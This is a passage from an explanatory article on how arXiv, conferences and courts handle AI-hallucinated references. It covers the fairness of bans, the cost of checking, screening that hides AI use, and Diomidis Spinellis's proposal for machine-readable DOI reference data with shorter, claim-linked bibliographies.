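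Penalties may also fall hardest on people with the least experience. Sholto David, who investigates research misconduct, worries in particular that students will be caught out. Zhao and colleagues found in their audit that arXiv papers with fabricated references had senior authors who had published far less than others. A year's ban harms a doctoral student more than a professor with a long record, and joint responsibility means the student can be punished for a co-author's mistake. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, replied in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that arXiv's measure is aimed mainly at paper mills and that authors can appeal. This is reassuring only if appeals work, and arXiv has not published their outcomes.

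People without lawyers account for most of the American cases. Florida's rule applies to them as it does to lawyers, although they can usually search only free collections of case law. Still, a layperson can understand that a cited case must exist more easily than what counts as good grounds for an argument, and judges often give only a warning.

Checking is also laborious. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed out in Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts a year may break arXiv's rule, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If arXiv punished only a few, he added, the risk would be too small to deter anyone. At ICLR, about one manuscript in 20 had a flagged reference. At that rate, arXiv's moderators would have had to check about 2,000 of September's submissions by hand. They cannot leave the decision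 to software, because automatic checkers wrongly flag too many real references. Sigurðsson said the main difficulty is testing and installing tools that soon become outdated.

Bans may also move the problem elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, founder of a company that provides AI help for peer reviewers, told Nature that banned researchers "will still do research, just elsewhere". Dietterich replied that this was no reason for arXiv to post their work, and that platforms need to cooperate. Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, has informal evidence that a small number of people produce much of the worst material. If so, a few bans could have a large effect, at least on the platform that imposes them.

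Finally, screening may hide careless AI use without reducing it. An author can run a machine-written paper through a reference checker, delete the references it flags and submit the paper. Miller expects hallucinated references to disappear within a few years, or even months, as models improve. Readers would then lose one of the few signs of undisclosed AI use that they can confirm. arXiv's October limit suggests that this is already a concern, because it applies to every author and requires no evidence of error. Boboris describes it as a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors with more capable tools.

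This objection is a good reason not to treat a clean reference list as proof of anything, but screening is still useful. A doctor reading a review article is better off if every cited trial exists, even if a model wrote the review.

### Spinellis's proposal

In August 2026 the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis suggested changing how papers cite sources instead of punishing authors. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, he first proposes that each paper include machine-readable data for its references, taken from the agencies that register DOIs. A program could compare that data with the official records in seconds and count the references without a DOI, which a person would need to check. A second program would compare the printed references with the data, in case a model had altered only the text.

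This would make checks much easier, because the program would no longer have to extract titles from a PDF, the step that caused most of İlter's false alarms. Rao and Callison-Burch got their best results in a similar way, by giving the model the official record. But it would help less with books, theses and court decisions, many of which have no DOI.

Spinellis doubts that checking references' details is worth doing, because accurate details do not prove that a source supports the claim. He argues that many references serve only to show that the author knows the field and to raise citation counts. Now that a model can supply a plausible list on request, a long bibliography is no longer evidence of scholarship. He notes that Einstein's first paper on special relativity cited nothing. He proposes that conferences require fewer references, each tied to a claim, and replace the customary survey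 of related work with a recorded, AI-assisted literature search that others can inspect.

The Einstein example is weaker than it looks, since he was not summarising other people's experiments. In a medical review the references are the evidence, so shortening the list could hide gaps. Sanders's argument also counts against the proposal, because references added out of habit are an easy way to find papers that nobody checked. If authors cited only the works they relied on, there would be fewer false references to find, but each would matter more.
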